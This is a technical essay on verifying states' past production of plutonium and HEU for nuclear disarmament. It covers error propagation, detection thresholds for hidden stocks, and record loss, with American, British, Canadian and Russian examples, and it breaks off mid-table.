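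UNIDIR also argues that a dishonest state would take a considerable risk, because it could never be sure that its false records would withstand decades of scrutiny. UNIDIR thinks the known attempts at concealment suggest that success is difficult. But it also says that the only known attempts are the ones that failed, so they provide little evidence of how often a careful government would succeed.

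If inspectors found a significant discrepancy, the state would have to explain it and correct its declaration. An amnesty could encourage a new government to admit that its predecessor had lied. UNIDIR offers no good way to compel a state that refuses to explain, though it expects other states to reconsider their own disarmament until the matter is resolved. That prospect would deter cheating less if the discrepancy were found only after the other states had given up their weapons.

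### The precedent of Canada, Germany and Japan

The initial reports of Canada, Germany and Japan gained credibility over years of routine safeguards, which offers some support for checking declarations late. Governments can add to this credibility by publishing more than they must. Japan issues an annual account of its plutonium that is more detailed than the version it submits to the IAEA, and Germany includes its civil HEU in its voluntary annual report on plutonium.

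Canada is the closest of the three to a military case, because it once made plutonium for the United States. It separated about 17 kg of plutonium between 1949 and 1954, then produced about 250 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in spent fuel between 1959 and 1964. After Canada concluded an Additional Protocol in 2000, it had to account for this work. A former IAEA official told UNIDIR that Canada had submitted more than 300,000 pages of records, and that its good faith had helped the Agency analyse them in a reasonable time.

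In 2005 the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" for Canada, meaning that it had found no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. This was 41 years after Canada stopped producing material for the United States. Inspectors can therefore resolve a military account decades later if the state has kept its records and wants to help.

However, Canada had no warheads to protect and had made very little plutonium. The 267 kg is enough for about 67 weapons, while the American account covers nearly 400 times as much production. By the end of 2016, the IAEA had reached the broader conclusion for 69 countries. Some had large civil nuclear industries, but all belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

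### When to finish, and how much confidence is enough

The case for early baselines is much closer to deferred verification than to a ban on new production alone. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Fetter (1996) wanted states to start declaring and checking their stocks at once, but he expected the amount of material in each type of warhead to remain unverified for a long time. In the final stage of disarmament, inspectors would measure the material from dismantled weapons and compare it with the original declarations. He thought the prospect of this check would give states a powerful incentive to declare accurately from the start. Podvig's closed segment turns much the same idea into a formal account.

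Fetter thought that the full accounting might finish decades after states had dismantled their last warheads. The United States had no facility to process the plutonium cores of its weapons, and cleaning up the old production sites would take decades. He also considered undeclared stocks a harder problem than measuring declared ones, however precise the measurements.

The disagreement about timing mainly concerns the open segment. UNIDIR expects inspectors to examine past production over a long period while relations between states improve, and it sets no deadline. The argument for early baselines implies one, because if an unexplained 600 weapon-equivalents would be intolerable at a limit of 100 warheads, inspectors have to do most of the work on past production before arsenals get that small. States that want to ban only new production need no deadline for old stocks, since they don't intend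 to check them.

The three views also differ on how much confidence is enough. Anyone who rejects a treaty on old stocks because inspectors can't prove completeness is demanding more than the IAEA can offer for any country. UNIDIR is willing to accept much less than proof. It says states that want to eliminate nuclear weapons will have to assume that the process works "despite its known limitations".

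For Fetter, the answer depends on the rest of the security system. Strong defences against a small nuclear attack, or firm promises to help its victims, would make a few hidden bombs less valuable, so states could accept more doubt. He thought disarmament would become possible when small-scale cheating no longer seemed "very likely or very important", even if it remained possible. This standard requires less than proof, but starting early still helps, because other governments will judge how likely a state is to cheat partly from its record under inspection.

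## How uncertainty grows with the amount produced

Negotiators need to know how large the error in estimates of past production is likely to be before they can set a deadline for checking old stocks. The error in tonnes is generally larger for a programme that made more material. But it doesn't have to grow as fast as production, because errors at different plants partly cancel if they have different causes.

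Physicists usually state the margin as a standard error. If they repeated an estimate many times, with new random errors each time, about two-thirds of the results would fall within one standard error of the true value and about 95 per cent within two.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose a state made P tonnes of plutonium in N reactors, each producing P/N. Inspectors estimate the output of every reactor, and each estimate contains two errors. One, of typical size b, is the same percentage at every reactor, as if the inspectors had used a single scale that reads too high. The other, of typical size e, varies at random from one reactor to the next.

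At each reactor the shared error comes to bP/N tonnes. It always has the same direction, so across all N reactors it adds up to bP. The independent errors partly cancel, since some estimates will be too high and others too low. For errors of this kind the squares add up, which gives N × (eP/N)², or e²P²/N, and the square root of that is eP/√N. Combining the two parts in the same way gives the standard error of total production:

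σ = P√(b² + e²/N)

Take reactors that each made 10 tonnes, with a shared error of 2 per cent and an independent error of 5 per cent:

| Reactors | Production (tonnes) | Independent error (tonnes) | Shared error (tonnes) | Combined error (tonnes) | Combined error (% of production) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
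| 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 2.1 |

When a programme grows from 10 reactors to 100, production and the shared error both grow tenfold, but the independent error grows only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. As the programme expands, the combined error as a share of production falls towards 2 per cent but never below it.

The square-root rule assumes that the state makes more plutonium by adding reactors. If it runs the same ten reactors for twice as long and the percentages stay the same, even the independent error doubles, from 1.6 to 3.2 tonnes. The rule could still apply if operators measured each year's output independently, because each year would then count as a separate source of error, and N is in effect the number of such sources.

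Whether an error is shared depends on where it comes from. Kutt, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Göttsche (2018), in *Understanding Uncertainties in Nuclear Archaeology*, trace errors in reconstructed plutonium production to old measurements, incomplete records, inspectors' new measurements, published nuclear data and computer models. Errors in old measurements can differ between plants, unless one laboratory calibrated all the instruments. Nuclear data and models are more likely to produce shared errors, because analysts would use the same ones for every similar reactor. (A count of AI chips would have a shared error if every year's total relied on the same faulty sales figures.)

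### Accuracy figures for the graphite method

The best-tested way to estimate a reactor's past plutonium output is to analyze its graphite. Many production reactors, including those that made almost all of Russia's weapons plutonium, use graphite to slow neutrons. The neutrons gradually change the isotopic makeup of trace impurities in the graphite. Analysts measure these changes in samples to work out how many neutrons passed through the core, then use a model of the reactor to calculate how much plutonium formed in the fuel.

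Published accuracy figures for this method range from 1 to 10 per cent, mostly because they describe different things. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) gives an error of 7 per cent for a single reactor with about 30 samples if inspectors know very little about how it ran, such as the graphite temperature only to within 400°C. The error falls to 2.55 per cent with the information the team thought realistic for Russian sites, where inspectors would know the temperature to within 40°C. By 2014, Wood and colleagues were quoting less than 2 per cent for well-characterised reactors.

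These figures refer to plutonium formed in the reactor, but a weapons programme can use only what the reprocessing plant recovers. At Hanford, the main American production site, recovery varied from roughly 95 to 99 per cent, and Wood and colleagues estimated that this variation adds an error of 1 to 2 per cent. Combining a 2 per cent error with the 2.55 per cent error above gives an error of about 3.2 per cent in the amount of plutonium separated from one reactor's fuel. Diakov's figure of 3 to 7 per cent, in the collection by Podvig and colleagues, also allows for reprocessing losses and seems to run from well-documented reactors to badly documented ones.

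The 5 per cent figure comes partly from the method's one full-scale blind test. Between 1995 and 1997, analysts took 90 samples from a commercial reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales without seeing its production records. They estimated that it had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a calculated error of 5.2 per cent. Their estimate was within 0.3 per cent of the operator's records. This is an excellent result, though the analysts needed special statistical techniques to correct a bias in the isotope measurements. It is also only one result, and if the true error was 5.2 per cent, they would have come this close by luck about one time in 20.

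| Standard error | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Under 2% | Plutonium formed in one well-characterised graphite reactor |
| 2.55% | Plutonium formed in one Russian reactor, with realistic information |
| About 3.2% | Plutonium separated from that reactor's fuel |
| 5.2% | The Trawsfynydd reactor, as calculated before the comparison |
| About 7% | Plutonium formed in one reactor, with very little information |
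| 3–7% | Separated plutonium, with good or poor information |
| 1.4% | Total for 13 reactors with errors of 5% each, if all the errors are independent |
| 1.0% | Total for all Russian reactors with errors of about 3.2% each, if all the errors are independent |

The last figure can be used to check the formula. For 13 equal reactors with no shared error, the formula gives 3.2 per cent divided by √13, or 0.9 per cent. Wood and colleagues get 1.0 per cent, or 1.45 tonnes out of 145, because the reactors produced unequal amounts, from 53 kg to over 19 tonnes. The errors therefore cancel about as well as they would for ten or eleven equal reactors.

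The formula also shows how much depends on the assumption of independence. In the 2002 calculation, 2.4 of the 2.55 per cent comes from cross-sections, the nuclear data that express how readily an atom absorbs a neutron. (These parts combine as squares, so the other errors together contribute about 0.9 per cent.) If the published cross-section for an impurity is wrong, every estimate that relies on it will be wrong in the same direction. Reprocessing losses may also be partly shared, since several reactors at one site could send fuel to the same plant. With the outputs and percentages that Wood and colleagues use, the error for all Russian plutonium would be:

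| Errors that all the reactors share | Error in the total (%) | Error in the total (tonnes) | Weapon-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.5 | 360 |
| Reprocessing losses | 2.1 | 3.1 | 780 |
| Cross-sections | 2.5 | 3.6 | 900 |
| Both | 3.1 | 4.6 | 1,140 |

Wood and colleagues acknowledged that estimates for similar reactors could not be completely independent, but replied that the isotope ratios in each core are independent and largely determine the results. The ratios are independent, but that does not show that the errors are. By their own account, the error in measuring the ratios is insignificant next to the others, so averaging it out would barely reduce the total error. They also treated the 1 to 2 per cent uncertainty for reprocessing as a practical limit on any national estimate, whereas the later calculation averages it away with the other errors.

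A better argument for the method is that analysts can compare several impurities in the same core. Different elements have different cross-sections, so one wrong value would make their estimates disagree. Even a 4.6-tonne margin would clearly improve on the 8-tonne margin in outsiders' estimates.

More recent work is less optimistic about single reactors. Jung and Göttsche simulated a Canadian heavy-water design and North Korea's graphite reactor at Yongbyon in a conference paper (listed under Rademacher, Göttsche and Jung 2021, in *Nuclear Archeology*). They found intervals of about 10 per cent either side of the estimate, and thought previous work might have understated the uncertainty. The largest source of uncertainty was burn-up, or how long and hard the reactor had used its fuel. Their figure is a tolerance interval, which is wider than a standard error. If the interval is meant to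 cover about 95 per cent of cases, the standard error is about 5 per cent, which is within Diakov's range.

### Why removals do not reduce the error

Suppose a state is estimated to have made 100 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 2 tonnes. It then removes exactly 90 tonnes under inspection. The expected stock is now 10 tonnes, but the standard error is still 2 tonnes, because inspecting the removal doesn't show how much the state made. The relative error has risen from 2 to 20 per cent, so old production errors matter more as arsenals shrink.

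In practice the removals have errors of their own, which usually make matters worse. If R is the total removed, the error in the expected stock follows from:

σ² (stock) = σ² (P) + σ² (R) − 2Cov(P, R)

The last term is the covariance, which measures whether the errors in production and removals tend to move together. If they are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and an error of 1 tonne in the removals would raise the total error from 2 tonnes to 2.24. Errors that move together can partly cancel. If a plant's managers assumed that 5 per cent of its output went to waste, and overestimated output by 2 tonnes, they would also overestimate waste by 0.1 tonnes, so the error in the expected stock would be 1.9 tonnes. But errors in different removals can reinforce each other, for example if one faulty instrument measured both the waste and the material sent for reactor fuel.

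Wood and colleagues conclude that controlling the disposal of plutonium to the gram is inefficient while other entries in the account remain uncertain by tonnes. In the example, eliminating the 0.2-tonne error in removals would reduce the overall error only from 2.01 tonnes to 2.00, so the inspectors' time would be better spent on the old reactors.

Russia shows the same effect on a much larger scale. Podvig estimated that it had produced about 1,250 tonnes of HEU, with an error of 120 tonnes, or about 10 per cent. Russia has since diluted or used much of this. The latest estimate of what remains available for weapons is 672 tonnes (appendix to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*). The error is still 120 tonnes, which is now 18 per cent of the remaining amount.

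A state's promise not to use material in weapons can also change the percentage error, without anyone learning more about how much the state produced. The estimate of Russian plutonium available for weapons has fallen from 128 tonnes to 88, apparently because analysts no longer count 40 tonnes that Russia promised not to use. The error stayed at 8 tonnes, so it rose from 6 to 9 per cent of the total. A law that Russia enacted in October 2025 may have withdrawn the promise for 25 of those 40 tonnes. Counting those 25 tonnes again would raise the total to 113 tonnes and cut the error to 7 per cent.

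### The smallest hidden stock that inspectors could detect

Inspectors can turn these errors into a test of the inventory difference, or residual, H:

H = production − removals − measured stock

If the state is honest, H should be close to zero, and any difference from zero comes from errors. If the state is hiding material and the inspectors' figures for production and removals are independent of its lies, H should be close to the size of the hidden stock. The standard error of H combines the errors in all three terms.

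The inspectors must choose a value of H above which they will raise an alarm. If the errors are normally distributed, H will exceed 1.645 standard errors in only 5 per cent of honest states. If the inspectors set the alarm at that threshold and the standard error is 2 tonnes, the alarm level is 3.3 tonnes.

Inspectors would miss a hidden stock of 3.3 tonnes half the time, because H would be equally likely to fall above or below the alarm level. For them to detect a hidden stock 95 per cent of the time, it would have to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level, or 3.29 standard errors in total. That is 6.6 tonnes of plutonium, or about 1,650 weapon-equivalents, even though the standard error is only 2 per cent of 100 tonnes.

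Governments could choose other standards:

| Honest states wrongly accused | Cheating states detected | Hidden stock, in standard errors | Hidden stock if the standard error is 2 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.7 | 3.4 tonnes |
| 5% | 50% | 1.6 | 3.3 tonnes |
| 5% | 95% | 3.3 | 6.6 tonnes |
| 1% | 99% | 4.7 | 9.3 tonnes |

Accepting more false alarms might be reasonable if an alarm leads only to questions and further measurements, but not if other states respond to it by leaving the treaty.

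For Russian plutonium, the graphite method has an error of 1.5 to 4.6 tonnes, so the smallest hidden stock that inspectors could detect at the 5 and 95 per cent standard would be about 5 to 15 tonnes, even if they knew the removals and the present stock perfectly. The invented state in the earlier examples hid only 0.3 tonnes of HEU. If the standard error of H were half a tonne, inspectors would raise the alarm in about 15 per cent of such cases, compared with 5 per cent if the state were honest.

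The rule is also too favourable to the inspectors in some respects. It assumes they know the size of their own errors, but a shared bias they had overlooked could raise H for an honest state or lower it for a dishonest one, and repeating the same measurement would not reveal the bias. If nobody can check the waste figure, the state can falsify it, as in the earlier example, which makes the threshold meaningless.

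### Gaps in the American and British accounts

In the largest programmes, even a small percentage gap is a large amount of material. Diakov calculates that a gap of 1 per cent in HEU production would be about 8 tonnes for the United States and 12 for Russia, or about 530 and 800 weapon-equivalents. One per cent of the official American production figure of 1,045 tonnes is more than 10 tonnes. Diakov uses a base of about 800 tonnes, which is probably lower because material of lower enrichment is converted into its weapon-grade equivalent.

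The gaps in the published accounts are somewhat different:

| Account | Gap (tonnes) | Direction | Gap as % of the measured stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plutonium | 2.4 | Less than expected | 2.5 |
| American HEU | 3.2 | Less than expected | 0.4 |
| British plutonium | 0.29 | More than expected | 3.8 |
| British HEU | 0.22 | More than expected | 1.0 |

The American gaps are larger than the British ones in tonnes but smaller as percentages, as one would expect if some errors are shared and others independent. The American plutonium stock is about 13 times the British one, and its gap is about 8 times as large. The square-root rule would give a gap 3.5 times as large, and strict proportion would give one 13 times as large. This supports the formula only weakly, because each gap results from one set of errors, which could have cancelled by chance, and the two countries kept their accounts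 differently.

Inspectors can learn little from a gap without knowing its standard error, which the United States has not published for its plutonium account. The American gap of 2.4 tonnes would exceed the alarm level only if the standard error were below about 1.5 tonnes, or 1.3 per cent of all the plutonium the country acquired. Wood and colleagues expect estimates for the American reactors to be slightly less accurate than those for the Russian ones, because some American reactors used heavy water instead of graphite. Depending on which errors the reactors share, the American gap could be above or below the alarm level.

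Some of the missing plutonium may be in the ground. The first American account, in 1996, had a gap of 2.8 tonnes. Clean-up contractors at Hanford estimated that slightly less than 2 tonnes remained in waste and in soil beneath the plants, and Wood and colleagues thought that much of the missing material was there. The 2012 update recorded 4.4 tonnes more plutonium in waste, but the gap shrank by only 0.4 tonnes. The measured stock fell by 4.1 tonnes over the same period, so most of the extra plutonium in waste had apparently been counted as stock before.

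Both British gaps are gains, so H is negative. Wood and colleagues mistakenly call the HEU gap a shortfall, while Podvig and colleagues correctly call it a gain. Since a gain doesn't suggest hidden material, the British gaps give some idea of how large honest errors can be.

### The error in national and world stocks

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, publishes the standard estimates of these stocks. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. The panel's national figures for that material, as Kristensen and Korda print them, are:

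| State | HEU for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 |
| India | – | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 |

India has another 6.1 ± 2.4 tonnes of HEU for naval reactors and 11 ± 6 tonnes of plutonium from power reactors. Independent estimates of North Korea's HEU range from 330 to 1,860 kg, or 22 to 124 weapon-equivalents.

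The American and British figures have no error margins because they rest on official data, though they aren't necessarily exact. The others are mostly outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties" (notes to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*).

The latest tables give no margin of error for the world totals. Podvig and colleagues put the totals at the end of 2014 at 1,370 ± 125 tonnes of HEU and 506 ± 10 tonnes of plutonium. If the errors in the new national figures are independent, the combined error is about 120 tonnes for HEU and 10 tonnes for plutonium, including India's power-reactor plutonium. Russia accounts for nearly all of the HEU error. Perfect accounts from France, China, India and Pakistan would reduce the combined HEU error by less than half a tonne.

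The uncertainty of 120 tonnes is so large because much of it comes from a single national estimate, so errors can't cancel out. Podvig started with an estimate that Soviet and Russian plants had done 400 million units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment. A 5 per cent error in this total is 20 million units, or 100 tonnes of HEU. There is a further uncertainty of 9 million units in how much of the work went into low-enriched fuel, and of 40 tonnes from not knowing exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the depleted uranium. Wood and colleagues combine these uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives about 120 tonnes.

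They calculate that knowing the total work to within 1 per cent would cut the error to 45 tonnes. Their calculation seems to omit the uncertainty about low-enriched fuel. At their conversion rate of 5 tonnes of HEU per million units, that uncertainty would contribute another 45 tonnes and bring the combined error to about 63 tonnes, or 4,200 weapon-equivalents. They had no method for measuring enrichment this accurately because their techniques for HEU were still at an early stage.

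Across countries, the margins grow with the size of the stock, but more slowly than the stock does. Russia has about 140 times as much weapons plutonium as Pakistan, and its margin is 38 times as large, whereas the square-root rule would give about 12 times. The margin also depends on how much information is available. Israel has slightly more plutonium than India but a smaller margin. The margin for French plutonium has fallen from 1.8 tonnes in 2012 to 1.0 tonnes now, although the estimate of the stock is still 6 tonnes.

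A published margin of error can also be much too small. Philippe and Glaser argued in 2014 that France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte may have had less capacity to produce weapon-grade HEU, and produced it for a much shorter time, than others had assumed. Their estimates of the stock range from 6 ± 2 to 10 ± 2 tonnes. Even the higher estimate is 15 tonnes below the panel's central figure of 25 ± 6 tonnes. The estimates differ because they assume different operating histories for the plant, and a margin calculated from one history doesn't account for the possibility that the history is wrong.

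### Large output or poor early accounting

If errors came only from the amount produced, the gap in an account should grow roughly in step with production. Podvig and colleagues note that most gaps arose in the early stages of nuclear programmes. In the American plutonium account of 1996, about 1.9 tonnes of the 2.8-tonne gap (68 per cent) dated from before the late 1960s.

Poor early accounting probably matters as well as tonnage. The American and British governments both blame the primitive measurement systems of the early years, and the Americans also had no computers to keep track of material. But the 68 per cent figure doesn't prove that accounting mattered, because much of the plutonium was also produced early. The gap per tonne would have been about twice as large in the early period as in the later one if half of all production had come before the late 1960s, but slightly smaller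 if 70 per cent had.

Wood and colleagues list operating dates for the 14 American production reactors, and about two-thirds of the reactors' combined years of service came before 1968. On this measure, tonnage alone could explain when the gap arose. The measure is crude. Operators raised the reactors' power over time, so an early year produced less plutonium than a later one, but some of the later years went mainly into making tritium, another weapons material.

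To separate the two causes, inspectors would need each plant's gap for each year, the amount of material it handled, and its measurement methods. When a plant installs better instruments, the gap per tonne should fall if poor accounting is the main cause, but stay about the same if output is. Inspectors could also compare two plants that used the same instruments but handled very different amounts.

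The direction of the gaps would help too. Suppose a plant handles 5 tonnes a year for 20 years with an error of 1 per cent. If the yearly errors are independent, some years will show a gain and others a loss, and the total error will be about 0.2 tonnes. If a faulty instrument causes the same error every year, the gaps will be all losses or all gains, and the total will reach 1 tonne. A long run of losses could also mean that somebody was removing material, so inspectors would have to examine the instrument before accepting it as the explanation.

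Glaser and Göttsche describe three ways for a state to declare its past production: by year for the whole country, by plant over its whole lifetime, or by year for each plant. Annual national figures mix good plants with bad ones, and lifetime figures for each plant mix early accounting with late. Inspectors could make these comparisons only with the third format, and they would need the gaps reported in the same detail. The American accounts already include annual production and a breakdown by site, so the United States could probably run this test on its own programme before any treaty required it.

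## How records and physical evidence are lost, and what can replace them

The United States can look for the causes of its gaps because it still has annual figures for each site. Other governments may have lost theirs, and the case for declaring early rests on the assumption that they will lose more the longer they wait. The rate of loss depends on the kind of evidence. A reactor's paper charts may last five years, while its graphite core remains useful until someone demolishes it.

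### Records with an expiry date

British companies had to keep early HEU records for only 30 years, and by 2006 many were gone. The government did not decide to account for its past production until 1998. By then, companies could legally have destroyed any records from before 1968, including those from the years when measurement was poorest. Some of the surviving records are of limited use. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024) reports that the people who wrote them sometimes rounded the figures or left out the unit of mass.

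The plutonium records were better. The Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, published in 2000, explains that staff made a record each time material moved between sites. Auditors could therefore start from the delivery records at Sellafield, the reprocessing site, and check them against any surviving receipts at Aldermaston, the weapons site. The ministry had very high confidence in the records for the 1980s and 1990s, and less in those from before the mid-1960s. Keeping records at two sites is safer than keeping them at one, because a fire or a manager clearing out old files is unlikely to destroy both copies.

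Some of the missing figures never existed, so an earlier declaration would not have provided them. When asked in the British Parliament for the amounts of HEU and plutonium unaccounted for since 1960, a minister replied that nuclear accountants had introduced the concept only in April 1970, so he had no comparable figures for earlier years (Hansard, 1981). The United States also collected only limited accounting data until 1970.

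Well-run civil reactors lose records too. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) examined the archive of JEEP II, a 2-megawatt research reactor in Norway that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators had no legal duty to keep historical records for any set period. They kept all the handwritten logbooks, but not all the paper rolls from the chart recorders, which traced temperatures and other readings continuously and used about 700 metres of paper in a typical year. The shelves holding the rolls were labelled with an instruction to discard them after five years. About 75 rolls remain, all from 2008 to 2013, and their ink has faded. This loss was tolerable because the operators also copied the main readings into the logbooks at least once an hour.

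Digital files are easier to store than paper but need constant attention, because they can become corrupt without anyone noticing.

Some weapons programmes keep records at least as well as civil ones do. Reistad and colleagues mention reports that the operating records of many, perhaps all, American plutonium production reactors still exist. The United States may therefore have lost much less evidence through delay than Britain did. Little is publicly known about the records of the other nuclear-armed states.

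### People who can explain the records

In June 1998 a working group at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, reported that it could not account for 170 kg of HEU from the 1960s, about 11 weapon-equivalents. The Herald recounts that some people suspected the uranium had gone to the weapons programme at Aldermaston. The site's operator said the missing material had never existed, and a government review agreed. Modern Power Systems' *No evidence of loss found* reports the review's explanation that the working group had misunderstood the accounting terms in 30-year-old records. According to an official answer in Hansard (1999), modern accounting would have shown a gap of well under 86 kg of uranium-235, less than 1 per cent of what Dounreay processed over the period.

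The review may well have been right, but the government and the operator both had an interest in its conclusion. Foreign inspectors would have found it hard to decide whom to believe without someone who had kept those accounts and could explain what the words meant. Even at JEEP II, a simple reactor whose design never changed, the researchers relied on an experienced staff member and said they would otherwise have struggled to see why some entries mattered.

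Evidence from former workers' memories disappears within a working life and a retirement. Most large military production ended by the early 1990s. An operator who was 30 when a plant closed in 1990 is 66 now, and one who was 30 in 1955 would be 101. States can still interview people about the last years of production, but it is almost certainly too late to do so for the first decade, when many of the gaps arose.

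### Plants and waste

A state can demolish a plant in a few years, destroying the physical evidence it held. The United States finished demolishing K-25, its first gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, in 2013, so nobody can now sample its equipment in place. Diakov notes that some plutonium production reactors no longer exist either. The evidence is permanently lost unless somebody took samples beforehand.

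Sampling can be postponed as long as the reactor is still standing. In 2022, British and American specialists practised taking graphite samples from a shut-down British reactor, nearly three decades after the two countries first did so at Trawsfynydd. Reactors that used heavy water instead of graphite contain less permanent material to sample, and nobody had validated a method for them when Diakov wrote.

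For an enrichment plant, the best substitute for lost records may be its tails, the depleted uranium left over from the process. Natural uranium contains a trace of uranium-234, and the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the tails indicates how far the plant enriched its product. The amounts of these isotopes hardly change over thousands of years. But Diakov points out that the share of uranium-234 in natural uranium can vary by more than 10 per cent between samples, and that some plants used uranium recovered from reactor fuel, which has a different composition. Operators have also run old tails through the plant again to extract more uranium-235, which changes their composition.

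Demolition can uncover evidence as well as destroy it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers dismantling an old fuel fabrication plant at Dounreay found 2.29 kg of HEU, some of it in ventilation ducts. Such finds can help explain old gaps in material accounts if someone measures the recovered material.

The liquid waste from reprocessing can outlast both the reactor and the reprocessing plant. It contains dozens of isotopes that formed in the fuel, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor and how long ago it came out. Some of this information fades as the isotopes decay. Caesium-137 and strontium-90 have half-lives of about 30 years, but europium-154 has a half-life of only 8.6 years. Waste from 1960 still has about a fifth of its caesium-137 but only half a per cent of its europium-154. Inspectors also lose access to the waste if a state buries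 it permanently, and their task becomes harder each time an operator mixes old waste with new.

### Why removals are harder to check

Removals generally leave much less evidence than production, but how much depends on where the material went.

Nuclear tests are among the worst cases of lost physical evidence. The United States has published details of its 1,054 tests, and Glaser and Göttsche suggest that other nuclear-armed states could use the explosive yields to judge whether the amount of material declared as used in the tests is credible. But a yield indicates only how much material fissioned. Fissioning one kilogram releases roughly 17 kilotons, so a 10-kiloton explosion consumes about 0.6 kg, whether the device contained 3 kg or 6 kg. The explosion scatters the rest through the rock or the atmosphere. If a state with 1,054 tests exaggerated the plutonium in each by half a kilogram,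 it could hide 527 kg, or about 130 weapon-equivalents.

Some test sites still hold a good deal of plutonium, but it is hard to measure. Around the time the clean-up at Semipalatinsk ended in 2012, a Kazakh survey found residue in five more areas. Göttsche concludes that an accurate inventory of the site appeared impossible.

Waste usually still exists somewhere, so inspectors can try to measure it. In 1996 the United States estimated that waste at Hanford contained 1.1 tonnes of plutonium, and a 2011 estimate raised this to 4 tonnes. One of the site's cribs, underground structures that let liquid waste drain into the soil, may have received 150 kg instead of the 27 kg previously assumed. Göttsche cites an estimate of 12.7 tonnes for the whole country, compared with 7.8 tonnes in the official account. Differences in what was counted as waste may explain part of the gap, since the higher figure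 includes 3.7 tonnes that the government knew about but had not originally put in that category.

Inspectors would struggle to disprove the false claim of 0.3 tonnes in waste from the earlier example, since even the American government, with full access to its own sites, can be wrong by tonnes. Better measurement would help, but it will be easier in some countries than others. Old American waste tanks contain sludge in places that samplers can't reach, and some residue clings to corroded steel. European countries generally keep such waste in a chemical form that is easier to measure.

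The main obstacle with naval fuel is secrecy. A submarine reactor consumes part of its HEU and leaves the rest in spent fuel. Inspectors could in principle examine that fuel, but navies keep its design secret. Glaser and Göttsche doubt that any measurement could accurately establish how much material a state has used in tests or naval reactors.

Transfers are much easier to check because the recipient has records too. By the Ministry of Defence's figures, 13.6 tonnes of plutonium left Aldermaston. About 13.3 tonnes went to other British sites or to the United States, 0.2 tonnes were consumed in tests, and 0.1 tonnes went to waste. Auditors could therefore look for a matching receipt for 98 per cent of the removals. A receipt would confirm only that the plutonium arrived, not how it was used. The ministry could not establish with certainty whether any British civil plutonium had gone into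 American weapons before 1964, because the necessary records do not exist.

### Reconstructing a week at JEEP II

Reistad and colleagues used the JEEP II reactor to find out what inspectors could learn from operating records alone. Inspectors would need to know when a reactor ran and at what power before they could calculate how much plutonium it made. The team chose a week in early 2010 at random and compared two sets of readings: paper charts of the cooling water's temperature as it entered and left the core, and a digital file of the electric current from detectors that respond to radiation around the reactor.

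At full power and normal water flow, the water left the core 6.15°C warmer than it entered. Each time the reactor shut down, this difference and the detector current both fell. On 6 February the records showed six shutdowns, and the reactor produced 67.1 per cent of the energy it would have produced at full power all day. Over the week the figure was 66.9 per cent, or 9.36 megawatt-days. Analysts could calculate the plutonium in each fuel assembly by repeating this for every period between refuellings and combining the results with records of which fuel was in the core.

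The test succeeded, but it covered only one week out of about 2,700, at a civil reactor whose fuel design never changed and whose operators wanted to help. It established the reactor's power but not its plutonium output. A military reactor from the 1950s would probably have patchier records and a history of modifications, and its owner might have falsified some of the papers.

### Testing old documents for forgery

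Inspectors who suspect a logbook would mainly want to know whether it was written on the dates it bears. Paper is hard to date, but an examiner can check whether a long series of volumes uses the same paper stock throughout. A careful forger could defeat this check by using old, blank paper.

Ink is often more informative. Manufacturers change their dyes and solvents, so the ingredients can show that an ink was not yet on sale at the supposed date. Ink also degrades with age, at a speed that depends on storage, so examiners get the best results by comparing pages that have been stored together. Two inks that look alike may appear different under infrared or ultraviolet light, which can expose a later alteration.

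A pen also presses faint marks into the sheets underneath. Specialised equipment can detect these marks up to seven sheets down, in documents up to 60 years old. A replacement page may lack the marks of the page that used to lie above it. This test may therefore already fail for logbooks from before 1966, when much of the early production took place.

The strongest check is probably whether the records are physically consistent with one another. To hide a month of operation at JEEP II, a forger would have to alter the temperature charts, detector files and handwritten logbooks so that all three agreed hour by hour. There are also some relevant records that the state can't alter. Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas, and during the Cold War aircraft and ground stations tracked its concentration in the atmosphere. A false reprocessing history would have to fit those measurements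 too.

Reistad and colleagues expect that if reasonable doubts about the documents persisted, inspectors would give the documents little weight and go back to physical samples. They also wonder why a state would bother to forge operating records when it could simply claim to have lost them, a claim that no examination of ink or paper can refute.

### Finding an undeclared campaign in mixed waste

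Göttsche's integrated method combines records with physical measurements, so that each can expose errors in the other. He tested it on an invented state that declares only one reactor campaign, which took place ten years ago and made plutonium that was not weapon-grade. The state conceals another campaign, from 30 years ago, that made plutonium better suited to weapons. The waste from both is in the same tank, which inspectors are allowed to sample.

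Five numbers describe the true history: the burn-up of the fuel in each of the two campaigns, the age of each of the two batches of waste, and the share of the mixture that came from the declared campaign.

| | Declared campaign | Undeclared campaign |
|---|---|---|
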